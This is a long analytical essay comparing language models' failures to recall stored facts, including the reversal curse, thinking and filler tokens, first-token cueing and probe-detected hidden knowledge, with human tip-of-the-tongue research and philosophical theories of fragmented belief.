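The main argument that reverse questions are a problem of recall comes from multiple-choice tests. When the models had to produce the answer themselves, 12 of the 13 did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. When the models chose from four answers, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Blind guessing can't explain this, since a model choosing at random would get at least five out of eight right only about 3% of the time. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no link from Paterson to Love and Money should struggle with the reverse question in any format.

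But a model given the options could recall who played bass in each band, which requires the fact only in the direction Wikipedia states it.

Lin, Fu and colleagues provide a way to test this objection in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024). They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion weights on the celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. Each celebrity's name appeared either only before or only after the description. They then asked the models for names and descriptions, both in open questions and in multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%. The table shows the range of scores across the six models.

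| Question | Trained with name first | Trained with description first |
|---|---|---|
| Give the name for a description | 0–4% | 85–94% |
| Choose the name for a description | 65–78% | 22–31% |
| Give the description for a name | 92–97% | 5–11% |
| Choose the description for a name | 65–75% | 24–28% |

On facts learned with the name first, the models reproduced the pattern in WikiProfile. They almost never produced a name from a description, but they chose the right name about 70% of the time in multiple choice. On facts learned with the description first, the same models chose at random, whether they had to pick a name or a description. Multiple choice should have helped with those facts too if it reveals a two-way link that open questions can't reach.

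The idea that models start from a name and check whether the description matches explains all four multiple-choice results. A model that has learned to go from a name to a description can answer both kinds of question, because a name always appears in either the question or the options. If a model has learned only to go from a description to a name, starting from a name doesn't help it answer.

Oddly, the models could produce a name from its description up to 94% of the time, yet couldn't pick the same name out of four. This resembles the recognition failure that Tulving and Thomson found in people, who recalled words they had just failed to recognise. The cause here seems to be a tendency to start from names. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, that fact began with a name between 70% and 100% of the time. One model had learned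 that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but it wrote that the composer was Xavier Pendleton, another of the options, and chose him.

The habit was hard to remove. Models trained on the description-first facts for 20 rounds instead of three still answered at chance, and practice questions about other celebrities improved their answers only about those celebrities. Before fine-tuning, the models also began with names more than 90% of the time when answering questions about real celebrities.

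In Lin and colleagues' results, the models succeeded only where they had learned to go forward from a name, so their success doesn't show that they had learned to go back. This fits the simpler explanation better than Lin and colleagues' own interpretation. Much like Calderon and colleagues, they see the success on name-first facts as evidence that the reversal curse is a problem of backward recall.

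The options in a WikiProfile reverse question are entities like the one that comes first in the article, which is often the article's title. A model could check each option by using it to recall the entity named in the question. For example, Love and Money is a good cue for recalling Bobby Paterson. If models do this, reverse questions should be no harder than direct ones in multiple choice, which is what Calderon and colleagues found. Their finding therefore can't show that the models had stored the reverse link.

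It doesn't show that the link was missing either. Lin and colleagues used small, older models and made-up facts, although they saw the same pattern in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. GPT-5 may answer multiple-choice questions differently. The WikiProfile answers could help settle this, because a model that checks each option by recalling the fact in the forward direction should do badly on reverse multiple-choice questions when it also fails the direct question about the same fact. A model that did well on those questions would have to be using another method.

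### How closely the two directions go together

When asked reverse questions, GPT-5 produced the first entity for 74% of the facts it had encoded, without thinking and with no options to check. This is better evidence than multiple-choice results that models learn some facts in both directions. The score is presumably much higher than the near-zero scores on invented celebrities because ordinary training text states many facts in both orders.

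If GPT-5 stored each fact as a single unit, we would expect success in one direction to go with success in the other, as Kahana found in people who had studied word pairs. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and the reverse questions for 74%. It would pass both for 61% of facts if the two were unrelated, and for 74% if it passed the direct questions for every fact it could reverse. According to the profiles, it passed both for about 65%, which is closer to the 61% expected if the two were unrelated.

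This comparison is rough. Excluding facts that GPT-5 had not encoded removes many that it would have failed in both directions, which makes the two directions look less related than they are. Chance variation in the answers has the same effect. Still, the figure fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that models store the two directions as separate entries. It also suggests that many reverse failures have a cause other than the fact being generally hard to recall.

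### Facts that come back with thinking

WikiProfile's strongest evidence that some facts are stored but out of reach comes from letting models think before they answer. The weights and the question stay the same, so anything the model adds has to come from what it had already learned. GPT-5 knew about 62% of facts without thinking and another 22% only with thinking. It had to pass the same four questions in both cases, so the difference between the rules for encoding and knowing can't explain the gain. The 22% slightly overstates the net gain, because Calderon and colleagues don't subtract the facts that a model knew without thinking but missed with it.

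Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two question types from 9 points to 2.

Calderon and colleagues considered three ways thinking might help. It might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer an answer from other facts. Or it might help the model recall a stored fact.

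More varied answers would make a model more likely to be right at least once, but they wouldn't make it right more consistently. Models trained to think, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, did become more consistent when they used thinking. The larger Gemma models had no such training, and when Calderon and colleagues told them to think step by step, they were right at least once on more questions but became less consistent. The benefit may therefore depend on the model's training, though these models also differ in size and in other ways.

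To separate recall from inference, Calderon and colleagues compared facts that the models had encoded with facts they hadn't. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models didn't know directly, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. One would expect this difference if thinking retrieves stored facts.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The strongest models had encoded nearly every fact, so few unencoded facts were left to compare, only about 40 for Gemini-3-Pro and 100 for GPT-5. Calderon and colleagues also acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably lacks the related facts from which it could infer the answer. They prefer recall as the explanation because the questions don't need several steps of reasoning.

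### Filler words and related facts

It isn't obvious why writing more text should help a model answer a question such as when someone entered a hall of fame. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, testing Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on two sets of 1,000 factual questions. SimpleQA-Verified contains difficult questions on many subjects, while the questions from EntityQuestions are simple ones about things like a book's author or a person's spouse.

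They drew 100 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would be right, for values of k up to 100. The advantage of thinking persisted and often grew as k increased. If a model only ranked the right answer a little too low, that answer should appear within 100 attempts even without thinking, so thinking should make little difference by then. Thinking didn't help more on questions that needed several steps of reasoning than on simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a firm conclusion.

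The extra text may help by letting the model do more computation, since attention can pass information from every added token to the final answer. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised the share of single answers that were correct from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

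The model might work better in thinking mode because of its training. As a control, the researchers also gave it the filler sentence only once, which helped less than repeating it. In one example, the model wrongly gave 2019 as the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, after a long run of filler but not after a single filler sentence. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

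The filler experiment is especially useful for distinguishing retrieval failure from learning failure. "Let me think." contains no information about Pennington, so it can't act as a better cue or give the model facts from which to infer the answer. The question itself was a sufficient cue once the model had more tokens in which to process it.

Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to recall, just as thinking of one concept helps people retrieve related ones. They call this factual priming. To test it, they used another model to extract the facts from Gemini's thinking. They removed any that repeated the question or linked an answer to it, then gave the rest to Gemini with thinking switched off. For comparison, they gave Gemini meaningless text of the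 same length.

The facts helped much more than the meaningless text. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini with thinking turned off named the wrong man. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler. This example involves more than priming, because a list of nine kings in order also gives the model its place in the sequence.

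The lists could still mention the answer as part of another fact, which would make the task partly one of recognition. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The lists then helped less, but still clearly more than meaningless text. If the model had already retrieved the answer when it generated the facts, its choice of facts could still hint at the answer without naming it.

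Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of thinking to the related facts, but they are referring to the chance of getting at least one right answer in many attempts. For single answers, filler seems to account for most of the benefit. With full thinking, about 28% of answers were correct on SimpleQA-Verified and 57% on EntityQuestions, only slightly more than with filler, although these two figures leave out a few questions.

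A model that generates its own cues can also generate false ones. On EntityQuestions, Gemini answered correctly 71.1% of the time when all the facts in its thinking were true, and 32.2% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, attempts containing false facts were still wrong more often, but the difference was smaller.

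Thinking can also help a model answer a reverse question when it hasn't learned the link in that direction. Asked which band Bobby Paterson formed, a model can list several Scottish bands and recall the members of each until it reaches him. Gekhman and colleagues noticed that Gemini often listed candidate answers in this way while thinking. This turns an open question into a multiple-choice one. Tulving and Thomson rejected this process of generating candidates and recognising the right one as an account of human recall. Gekhman and colleagues didn't analyse reverse questions separately, so we don't know how much of GPT-5's 19-point gain came from it. In the cases that did, the model had the fact in memory and needed a better cue to reach it, but it may never have learned the link from the bassist to the band.

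## Tip-of-the-tongue states and answers recovered by a first cue

When a model thinks before answering, it has to find its own cues, but researchers can also supply one. The most direct cue, short of the answer itself, is the beginning of the answer. Psychologists have long given such cues to people in a tip-of-the-tongue state, who can't produce a word they feel sure they know. In 2026, researchers in Seoul tried this with language models.

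### A word that won't come

Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "tip of the tongue" phenomenon*, ran the first experiment on these states. They read 56 Harvard and Radcliffe students definitions of rare words, such as "a flat-bottomed wooden boat" for "sampan". Students raised their hands if they couldn't think of the word but felt sure that they knew it and were about to recall it. While those who knew the word or had no idea waited, these students wrote down their guesses at its first letter and number of syllables, along with any words that came to mind with a similar sound or meaning. The experimenter then read the word out, and these students decided whether it was the one they had been looking for.

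The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states. In 233 of them (65%), they either recognised the word when they heard it or had already found the word they were after. They gave the right first letter in 57% of these cases. They guessed more syllables for words that had more, though their guesses were too high for short words and too low for long ones. They also wrote down 224 words that sounded like the target, such as "sandbag" for "sampan", and 95 with a similar meaning. The definitions described the meaning of the words but not their sound, so the students seemed to have retrieved part of the word.

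As Cleary and Schwartz (2025) point out in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, Brown and McNeill had no comparison for the 57%. They never asked for the first letters of words that students couldn't recall and didn't feel were on the tip of the tongue. People will sometimes guess a first letter correctly, because some letters begin many more words than others. In 1974, Asher Koriat and Israel Lieblich added the comparison and found that people did report more correct fragments when a word was on the tip of the tongue.

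A 2023 study by Huebert and colleagues suggests that people in a tip-of-the-tongue state may name the right first letter more often because they guess more. For example, if people guess the first letter in 80 of 100 tip-of-the-tongue states and get 20 right, then guess in 40 of 100 other retrieval failures and get 10 right, they name the right letter twice as often in the first case, but a quarter of their guesses are right in both. When Huebert and colleagues counted correct guesses as a share of all guesses, they found that accuracy was much the same whether or not people were in a tip-of-the-tongue state. Those who were did slightly better only at first letters, perhaps because they guessed common letters more often.

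In *Locating tip-of-the-tongue in lexical retrieval*, Ball (2025) avoided this problem by making every participant choose an answer. Participants studied word pairs and then tried to recall one word from the other. When they failed, they rated their state of mind and picked which of four words was related to the missing one. They chose more accurately when they reported a tip-of-the-tongue state, but only if the related word sounded like the target, not if it was similar in meaning or spelling. This modestly supports Brown and McNeill's idea that people in this state have access to some of the word's sound.

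### Feeling of knowing

A year before Brown and McNeill's paper, J. T. Hart studied a similar experience, the feeling of knowing, which is the judgement that one would recognise an answer one can't recall. Hart asked people to recall answers. When they failed, they judged whether they would recognise the answer, then took a recognition test. Their judgements predicted their results on the test.

According to Cleary and Schwartz, tip-of-the-tongue states also predict recognition well, even when people must pick the word from a set of alternatives. But the experience is more intense than an ordinary feeling of knowing, because the word seems about to come. It also takes up attention. In a 1982 experiment, people did worse at a second task while a word was on the tip of the tongue, but not when they didn't know it.

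### Why the word fails and why the person feels sure

In 1991 Deborah Burke and colleagues proposed that tip-of-the-tongue states come from a weak link between a word and its sounds. *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (American Scientist, 2008) explains this theory, the transmission deficit model. A speaker first selects a word that fits the intended meaning and then retrieves its sounds. The link weakens if the speaker rarely uses the word or hasn't used it recently, and it also weakens with age. People in their eighties have about four to five times as many of these states per week as people in their twenties.

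The theory predicts that saying a word makes it easier to find later. Rastle and Burke (1996), in *Priming the Tip of the Tongue*, had people pronounce the answers to some general-knowledge questions during a seemingly unrelated task. People later answered more of those questions correctly and had fewer tip-of-the-tongue states.

In 2006 Nate Kornell and Janet Metcalfe found that the wrong words that come to mind in a tip-of-the-tongue state are a result of the state, not its cause. This contradicts a rival theory, in which a wrong word comes to mind and blocks the right one. Burke and colleagues found that people were less likely to recover the missing word when another one kept coming to mind, but that doesn't prove the other word caused the failure. A weak link might both make the target hard to find and leave time for other words to appear.

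Neither theory has to explain why people feel so sure they know the word, because they may be inferring this from other clues rather than detecting the stored word. Metcalfe and colleagues tested this in 1993 with word pairs, varying how often people saw the cue and how well they learned its partner. Tip-of-the-tongue states became more common as the cue became more familiar, but the strength of the link to the partner made no difference. In 1998 Bennett Schwartz reported that people also had these states for questions with no answer, such as the name of the currency of a country that doesn't exist. They couldn't have had the answer in memory, though some may have reported the state to please the experimenter.

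Schwartz and Metcalfe later combined the two approaches. In their account, a word may fail to come because of a weak link, while the tip-of-the-tongue feeling arises when a person judges, from whatever has come to mind, that they could recall the word. The feeling is therefore useful but fallible evidence that the word is stored in memory. It is stronger evidence if the person produces the word after a cue that doesn't contain it.

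### Sounds that bring a word back

James and Burke (2000), in *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, had people read ten words aloud when an answer was on the tip of the tongue, then showed them the question again. For "abdicate", the list might include "abstract", "indigent", "truncate" and "locate", which share syllables with it. People found the missing word more often after reading such a list than after reading unrelated words. The lists didn't contain the answer or reveal its meaning, so people must already have known it.

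Lise Abrams and colleagues then tested which part of a word helps people recall it. Words that shared the target's whole first syllable helped more than unrelated words, but words that shared only its first sound did not. "Contact" helped people recall "contraband", while "extradite", which shares its middle syllable, and "husband", which shares its last, did not. Naming a picture of a motorcycle helped people recall "biopsy", presumably because it made them think of "bike".

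The cue's part of speech also mattered. The verb "banish" helped people recall "bandanna", but the noun "banjo" did not, although it has the same first syllable. American Scientist suggests that "banjo" competes with "bandanna" because both are nouns. For people in their late seventies and eighties, reading "banjo" made recall worse. So a wrong word can hinder recall, even if blocking is not the usual cause of tip-of-the-tongue states.

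These experiments hid the connection between the cue and the answer. A first-letter cue is different because people can use it to search for words or to guess. One experiment in the 1960s found that people recalled more of the answers they had missed when they were given the correct first letter than when they were given a wrong letter or none. Part of that benefit could come from guessing, as could part of the benefit when a language model is given a cue.

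### The first token of the answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue, a procedure they call First-Token Cueing. They placed the token at the start of the model's response, so the model continued as if it had written the token itself. At each step, the model took the most probable next token.

The study covered 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion weights. All are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The questions came from three English collections: TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and NQ-Open and WebQuestions, which contain questions people typed into Google. The main results exclude questions with single-token answers, because the cue would give away the whole answer. This left about 12,000 questions.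 Another language model marked the responses.

The cue corrected 22% to 49% of errors, depending on the model, and 40–50% in all but the three least accurate models. It also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, but far fewer than it corrected.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 93.8% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.4% | 48.6% | 8.1% |
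| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 44.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.0% | 46.7% | 4.2% |

Marking errors don't seem to explain the gains. One of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand, and the marking model gave the same result for 93% of them. Most of its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, and it didn't accept any wrong answers that followed a cue.

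Sok and colleagues chose the answer's first token as the cue because models seem to settle on an answer there. They measured a model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was highest at the first token of the answer. Entropy at that token predicted whether the answer would be correct almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer. When they tried longer cues on this model, the first token corrected more errors than all the later tokens combined.

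They also tested three other kinds of start, but only the correct start helped. A random token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by an average of 22.7 percentage points. A plausible but wrong token, taken from the model's likely choices, lowered it by 7–15 points in the two Llama 3.1 models. The phrase "Given the question, my answer is:" changed accuracy by less than one point in Llama 3.1 8B.

### What a correct start gives away

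A correct start also narrows the choice of answers, so a model might get the answer right without firmly knowing it. Suppose a model has to name the host city of the 1900 Olympics. It gives London, which is wrong, a probability of 0.30, and Paris, which is right, 0.20. Ten other cities have 0.05 each, and one of them is Prague. Without a cue, the model answers London. If it has to begin with "P", only Paris and Prague remain, and the probability of Paris becomes:

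P(Paris | starts with P) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.80

The model now answers correctly, although it has learned nothing and originally gave London a higher probability. It may have ranked Paris above Prague only because Paris is a bigger city that has hosted more events. The numbers in this example are invented, but about two-fifths of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B were of this general kind. In these errors, the correct first token was among the most probable ones that together held 95% of the probability, but the model chose another. The cue corrected about half of these errors.

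The three control starts show that the content of the cue matters, but they don't rule out guessing, because the content would matter for a guess too. A model that guessed Paris would also do badly after a random token or an "L", since both exclude the correct answer, and a generic phrase wouldn't narrow its choice.

The size of the benefit also depended on how informative the token was. In English, longer first tokens helped more. On a set of questions in seven languages, the cue helped every model in every language, but its effect was among the smallest in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter. A longer token usually leaves fewer possible answers, which explains the pattern at least as well as encoding specificity, the principle Sok and colleagues connect it with. Encoding specificity concerns what was stored with an item, not how precisely a cue identifies it.

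Better evidence comes from errors where the correct start was outside the model's likely candidates. The cue's advantage over the best of the model's own candidates was 10–16 percentage points when 2–20 answers in the collection shared its first token, but about 8 points when the token belonged to just one answer. If the cue worked only by giving the answer away, it should have helped most for unique tokens, so the model apparently used the question as well as the token. However, the collection contains only a fraction of the answers a model might consider, and unusual tokens may belong to more obscure answers, which would reduce their benefit.

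Sok and colleagues also had the models reason aloud about each question 16 times. At least one attempt was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B model, the figures were 62% and 47%. Citing Calderon and colleagues, Sok and colleagues take a correct attempt as a sign that the model has encoded the fact, but one success in 16 is a much easier standard than WikiProfile's. If the model in the Olympics example sampled its answers according to their probabilities, it would name Paris at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶).

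### Recognising a start without producing it

The crossed-cue test comes closest to separating recall from guessing. Sok and colleagues used only questions where the correct start was outside the model's likely candidates. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and tried each question with the start of its own correct answer and with the start of its partner's. For a question about an Olympic host city, the two starts might be "P" for Paris and "L" for London. They compared cases in which the model had originally given the two starts probabilities that differed by a factor of less than three.

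Each token was the correct start for one question and the wrong start for the other. This matters because a model will continue some tokens confidently whatever the question is. For example, it may write "ardo" after "Leon".

The four models tested changed their original answers about equally often after correct and wrong starts. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 74% of questions after a correct start and 78% after a wrong one. Whether a model drops its first answer is therefore weak evidence of what information it has stored. However, models continued the correct start with lower entropy than the wrong one, and so with more confidence, on 60–67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

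This is evidence against the view that the cue only narrows the choice, because the wrong start was the same type of answer and about as likely beforehand. But the effect is modest. Suppose a model is always more confident after the correct start if it has stored the fact, and otherwise favours either start equally often. A rate of 60–67% would then mean that it had stored between a fifth and a third of these facts. The share would be higher if a model's confidence is an unreliable sign of what it has stored.

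It could also be lower, because a model may recognise that a start fits without knowing the fact. A model that knows only that the Games were in France may continue "P" more confidently than "L" and reach Paris as the best-known French city. Sok and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with narrower types, such as cities and countries, and the preference for correct starts shrank only slightly, but these types still don't separate French cities from British ones. Even with the correct start, the four models gave exactly the right answer to only 30–36% of the questions in the main test, though this strict marking rejects some correct answers that are worded differently.

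Llama 3.1 8B could partly recognise a correct first character, but not well enough to find one reliably. Sok and colleagues had the model begin its answer with each of the 26 letters and ten digits. At least one of the 36 resulting answers was correct for 64% of questions, but picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. When the model's original first character had been wrong, the correct one led to a more confident answer than most of the alternatives did on 83% of questions, but to a more confident answer than the model's own choice did on only 40%.

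This partly resembles blocking, since the preferred wrong answer keeps the model from producing the correct one. But people in a tip-of-the-tongue state have already rejected the wrong word that comes to mind, while the model assigns its wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

A year before *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, had looked for knowledge that models don't express, without supplying any part of the answer. They say that a model knows a fact to the extent that it ranks correct answers above incorrect ones:

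K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

K depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities a model gives to tokens, either when it writes an answer or when someone asks it whether an answer is true. Internal scores can use any of the model's intermediate computations. If an internal score gives a higher K than every external one, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

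The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B with about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, products' manufacturers, singers' record labels and books' authors. Each model wrote 1,000 answers to every question, and the researchers added the correct answer if it was missing. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from incorrect ones from the model's internal vectors, using other questions so it couldn't have learned the test facts itself.

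One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers, two of them correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
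| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. The model gave the correct answer a higher probability in three of them, so K is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave 5/8, and the classifier gave 8/8.

Across all the questions, K was on average 40% higher in relative terms with the classifier than with the best external score, as 0.70 is to 0.50. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama did well when asked whether an answer was true. Asking Llama that question could therefore bring out much of what it failed to write.

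For 7.2% of questions, the model didn't produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the classifier ranked it above every incorrect one. The models were right on 21.2% of questions when they took the most probable token at each step. Having the classifier choose among the answers they wrote raised this to 23.7%, and it would have reached 32.0% if the choices had always included the correct answer.

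These cases are harder to explain as lucky guesses than cases where a cue promotes the model's second choice. But the classifier uses vectors the model computes after reading the proposed answer. So, as in the multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse, the model might recall the B58 from "Volvo Buses" without having learned to recall the company from the bus.

The way Gekhman and colleagues chose the candidate answers could also have helped the classifier. The correct answer came from a database, while the incorrect ones were the model's own attempts, some of which may have been odd or invented names. A classifier that had partly learned to recognize real, well-formed names would rank the correct answer higher without any knowledge of the fact. Gekhman and colleagues call a ranking without mistakes perfect knowledge, but they compared the correct answer only with the model's own errors,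 not with every plausible answer.

### Silence and fluent error

People with a word on the tip of the tongue know that they haven't found it. Brown or McNeill once tried to remember the name of Cornish Street and thought of "Congress", "Corinth" and "Concord", all of which he knew were wrong. A model in a comparable position will usually write a wrong answer as smoothly as a correct one. For example, Gemma gave BMW a probability of 76% as the maker of the Volvo bus.

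The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models. Sok and colleagues told them to give only the exact answer, with no explanation, which left little room to reply that they knew the answer but couldn't think of it. People also have tip-of-the-tongue states for words that aren't in their memory, as they did when asked about imaginary countries.

The models' closest counterpart to the feeling is their uncertainty at the first token. A randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy at its first token than a randomly chosen incorrect one between 63% and 83% of the time, depending on the model. Hart's participants instead predicted, after failing to answer, whether they would recognise the correct answer when they saw it. High entropy at the first token means an answer is more likely to be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model has the correct one stored.

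## How divided belief differs from failed retrieval

Someone who gives a wrong answer without hesitation may believe it in that situation and believe the right answer in another, with no failure of retrieval. Philosophers developed the idea of divided belief partly to describe such people. But many also apply it to someone who can't think of a name, so the line between divided belief and failed retrieval isn't obvious.

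### Two maps of one town

In 1982 the philosopher David Lewis described a mistake he had made about Princeton, where he taught. He had thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true.

Lewis denied that he had ever believed the contradiction. He wrote that his beliefs had been divided into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, another his belief about the railway's, and both fragments included the belief that the street and railway were parallel. When he put the fragments together, he immediately changed his mind and decided that the street and railway both ran northeast–southwest.

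Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. Asked which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. He always walks at right angles to get between the street and the track.

Egan argues that a single inconsistent set of beliefs, though it might seem a simpler explanation, doesn't fit Lewis's behaviour. It is hard to say how a person would act on an impossible map, but Lewis didn't give up or choose directions at random. In each place he acted on a map that made sense, and the two maps were inconsistent only when combined. Egan borrows Seth Yalcin's comparison of a person's beliefs to an atlas whose maps the person uses at different times.

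Robert Stalnaker generalized the idea in 1984, arguing that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what they do in a different kind of situation. He needed this because he defined a belief state as a set of possible worlds, the complete ways things might be that fit what the person believes. On this definition, a person believes something if it is true in every world in the set. Anything that follows from their beliefs is also true in all those worlds, so they must believe it too. A student who believed the axioms of arithmetic would therefore believe every theorem.

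Dividing beliefs into fragments weakens the unwelcome result that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) gives the example of someone who knows in one fragment that it is raining and in another that rain will cancel AC Milan's game. This person won't conclude that the game is off unless the two fragments are combined.

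Egan thinks fragments also explain much more ordinary lapses. He describes a woman, Lucille, who can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says "Yes, of course" when someone asks whether it was Gretl. He also describes a friend who was watching a film at home when a storm cut the power, and who then went upstairs to check email on a computer that needed the same electricity. The friend knew that computers need power but didn't use that knowledge when deciding to check email.

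Lucille's lapse is an ordinary retrieval failure, since she has no answer until she hears the right one. Lewis's case is different because he had an answer in both places, but the two answers conflicted.

### One probability function for each situation

In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) develop the idea with a crossword clue that asks for an English word ending in "MT". Two people know the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. One writes it in, while the other can't think of it and leaves the squares blank. Elga and Rayo say that both have the information, but only the first can access it to solve the clue. The second could still use it to answer "Is 'dreamt' a word of English ending in MT?"

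Elga and Rayo describe a state of mind with an access table, which gives each kind of choice a person may face its own probability function. Each function obeys the ordinary laws of probability, but different functions can disagree. Elga and Rayo give no numbers, so those in this table are invented. The numbers are for the person who got stuck, and they assume that a correct word earns 10 points, a wrong word loses 1 point and a blank scores 0.

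| Situation | Probability that "dreamt" is a word with this spelling | Expected points for writing it in |
|---|---|---|
| Working on the clue with "dreamt" in mind | 0.98 | 9.78 |
| Working on the clue without "dreamt" in mind | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The expected points are 10 times the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. Elga and Rayo's rule says people should do whatever has the highest expected value according to the function for their present situation. So the person is rational to leave the squares blank until "dreamt" comes to mind, and then to fill them in.

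A low probability for the right answer in an access table can mean that someone is at a loss or that he has a contrary belief. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe a man, Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When he hears her name, he can give the apartment, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't say. If he then gives each of 50 names, including hers, a probability of 0.02, he is at a loss. If he instead gives 0.90 to another neighbour, Carol Hughes, and still gives 0.02 to Beatrice Ogden, he has a contrary belief, although the probability of the right answer is the same. The two cases differ in whether the remaining probability is spread over many names or concentrated on one.

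On Elga and Rayo's account, a retrieval failure is a case of fragmentation, so the two explanations aren't rivals. One of Jack's fragments supplies the name and the other supplies nothing useful, whereas Lewis's fragments contradicted each other. The fragmentation and retrieval explanations conflict only over contradictions like Lewis's, or over the additional claim that the mind keeps its fragments in separate stores.

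Elga and Rayo don't make that further claim. An access table describes which information guides which choices, and they intend it to be neutral about how a mind stores or finds that information. They compare Jack's memory to a telephone book sorted by name, which has the same listings as one sorted by number but is almost useless for finding out whose number you have. But Jack's access table would be the same whether he had never formed a link from the apartment to the name or had formed one too weak to use. The table therefore can't distinguish retrieval failure from learning failure, and it would fit a language model with the reversal curse as well as it fits Jack.

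Access tables may also explain too little, because a table with enough rows could match any behaviour and would then just list what the person does. Egan (2021) presses this worry in *Comments on Elga and Rayo* and asks for further constraints. Elga and Rayo answer that the situations must be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. But the situations can't be too broad either. Egan adapts one of Stalnaker's examples to describe a chess player who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. Two belief states seem to be active at once, so a row has to specify what the person is doing as well as where and when.

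### Separate stores in the mind

One way to limit the number of fragments is to tie them to how the mind stores beliefs. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) proposes five theses about storage, each of which contradicts part of the familiar view that beliefs form a single connected web.

| Single web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|
| Unity: one database holds all beliefs | Isolation: beliefs sit in distinct structures that a person can access independently |
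| Quineanism: revising a belief takes account of the whole set | Locality: revision normally happens in one fragment at a time |
| Consistency: when one belief changes, the others adjust to fit | Inconsistency: a contradiction within a fragment prompts revision, but one between fragments need not |
| Uniqueness: the store contains no duplicates | Redundancy: several fragments may hold copies of the same belief |
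| Conservatism: a change that would require many other changes is unlikely | Multiple Resistance: the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change |

The theses predict that a change of surroundings will alter which beliefs people use, even if the change has nothing to do with the task. Bendaña and Mandelbaum find support for this in conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food, then hears the bell without food in a second room until it stops salivating. Back in the first room, it salivates again. This effect, called renewal, can persist even after 160 trials without food. They suggest that the first room reactivates a fragment that the later training did not change.

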